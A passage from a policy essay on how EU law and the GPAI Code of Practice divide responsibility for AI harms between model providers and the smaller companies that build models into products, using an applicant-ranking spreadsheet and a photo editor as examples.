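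The developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks. In the EU, a voluntary code of practice gives detailed guidance on these frameworks and requires the companies that sign it to decide who is responsible for each part of the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Each signatory has to assign all four within its own organisation, so the code gives none of them to anyone at Adobe or the photo-book company.

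Model providers' frameworks understandably focus on dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, which arise from what the model can do. A fake mugshot does little damage by comparison and hardly requires an advanced model. A provider can therefore follow its framework perfectly while an integrator puts the model into a badly designed product.

The spreadsheet example shows how much design can matter. The assistant might present 140 applicants as a numbered list, which suggests that it has good reasons to put one person 15th and another 16th. It could instead put the applicants in three broad groups, explain each decision and show the manager a few applications from the bottom group. Even with the same model, the manager would be much more likely to notice a mistake in the second version.

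The AI Act regulates design choices mainly in high-risk systems. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) explains that lawmakers first built the Act around the providers of systems and added separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. If a photo editor uses a third-party model, those rules apply to the model, while the labelling rules and the ban on sexual deepfakes apply to the editor. The Act otherwise requires little of the editor's everyday design.

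Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find a similar imbalance in the rules on malicious misuse. The Act itself contains relatively little about it, while the code of practice sets out extensive precautions for model providers. They also warn that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers, and that disclosure duties will not solve the problem when responsibility is spread among many companies.

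Small integrators have the most to lose from these gaps. Reed and colleagues point out that the companies that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers, yet they adapt them for the settings where harm occurs. The photo-book company could read all of a model's documentation and still not learn how often the model turns a holiday picture into a convincing mugshot, so it would have to test that itself.

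### Control at the model or in the product

The best argument for putting safeguards in the model is that one improvement can protect every product that uses it. If 500 software companies build in the same model, its developer can fix a weakness once, while 500 separate filters would vary greatly in quality. The developer also has specialists and has seen failures that no single integrator would discover. Refusing to help design a pathogen is a useful safeguard in every product, because almost no office program needs that ability.

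But the same approach would work badly for job applications. If a developer trained its model to refuse to rank applicants, the refusals would also break recruitment software whose makers had tested it carefully and accepted the provider's duties. The model can't reliably distinguish the spreadsheet from the recruitment software. The spreadsheet's maker could instead block such requests in its own program without affecting the recruitment software.

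The software would not catch every recruitment request. A manager could call the applicants "people" and the ranking a "priority order", perhaps without meaning to hide anything. False alarms would also annoy other users, such as a football coach choosing a team. A warning that people can dismiss would therefore be more sensible than a block, at least until the software can recognise recruitment reliably.

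Reed and colleagues, whose project received funding from Microsoft, suggest allocating responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The regulated organisation that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible. This is fairer than placing all the responsibility on one company, but it could be miserable for an injured person who had to work out each party's share before receiving any money. The Product Liability Directive handles this better by letting her claim from one company and leaving the companies to settle their shares among themselves.

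It makes sense for model providers to control dangers that are the same in every product, and for integrators to control those that depend on a product's purpose. Small integrators would still need help, so a model provider could supply filters that are on by default, together with test results for common uses such as photo editing. An integrator that switched a filter off would then have done so deliberately and could fairly be held responsible.

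The EU could also let a software company exclude high-risk uses only if it displays a warning inside the product. Before the assistant ranked any applicants, the manager would read that the software is not meant for recruitment and that her firm could become legally responsible for the system. The company would need to write only a sentence or two, and the manager could still send the 140 applications to a colleague instead.
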